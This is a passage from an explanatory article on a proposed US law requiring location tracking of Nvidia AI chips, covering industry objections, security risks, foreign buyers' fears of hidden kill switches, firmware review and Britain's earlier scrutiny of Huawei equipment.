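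The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill and in March 2026 called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may disagree. Foster told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

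The claim that location tracking is "infeasible" is hard to defend now that Nvidia requires Fleet Intelligence for some of its own customers. Fleet Intelligence and the H100 demonstration show that the software works for cooperative operators, but no published trial has tested a large location system against skilled smugglers.

Security is a more serious objection, because any program that collects information on a server and communicates with outside systems gives intruders one more thing to attack. A central record of where the world's AI chips are and who uses them would also interest spies and thieves.

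Supporters reply that a location check needs only a signed answer to a random number, which recent GPUs can already produce. The June amendment also directs Commerce to study whether each stronger method would introduce new vulnerabilities, and to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks. These precautions are sensible but do not remove the risk. A check with one narrow task should be much safer than a general monitoring program, and publishing its code would let outsiders look for mistakes.

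It is harder to tell whether tracking would drive away foreign customers. Opponents fear that customers who believe Washington is watching them will buy from Huawei instead. China's summons of Nvidia in July 2025 supports this concern, because the regulator cited the tracking proposal as one of its reasons even though the bill was still far from becoming law.

Supporters answer that a disclosed check should worry honest customers less than rumours of a secret one, and that Huawei's chips are still slower and scarcer than Nvidia's. These arguments may well hold for a cloud company in Malaysia, which already has to satisfy US export rules, but they are unlikely to persuade the Chinese government, which has its own reasons to replace Nvidia.

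### What could convince a foreign buyer?

Neither chip inspection nor attestation can prove that a GPU has no backdoor. Nvidia's denial is some evidence that there is none, because proof of a hidden kill switch would severely damage its sales, but the company would also deny having one if it did.

Letting independent experts read the source code of the GPU's firmware would give better assurance. They would also have to confirm that the chip runs the code they read. If compiling the code always produces exactly the same file, they could compile it themselves and compare the file's hash with the one in the GPU's attestation report. This would make a backdoor in the firmware much harder to hide, but it would not reveal anything about the chip's circuits.

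Britain suspected Huawei's telephone equipment for reasons similar to those China gives for suspecting Nvidia, and from 2010 a centre in Banbury examined the company's products and source code. It found many programming flaws, which British officials did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. But for years it could not confirm that the code it had examined matched the software in use, and its supervisors said they could offer only limited assurance. In 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after American sanctions made the company's future chip supply uncertain.

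A buyer can also make a backdoor less useful to an attacker. A GPU server with no internet connection cannot receive a remote command, and one with a restricted connection can send data only to approved addresses. Staff can also record the server's traffic and investigate anything unexpected. These measures protect against many backdoors even if nobody finds them. They would not stop a backdoor that activates on a set date or in response to a trigger hidden in ordinary data. A cloud company also cannot fully isolate its GPUs, because its customers need to connect to them.

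None of this would protect a buyer from a future US government order. The government could forbid Nvidia to supply repairs, new drivers or replacement chips, which would gradually make the buyer's GPUs harder to use even if they had no kill switch. A foreign government that fears this needs a second supplier more than it needs proof that its current chips have no kill switch.
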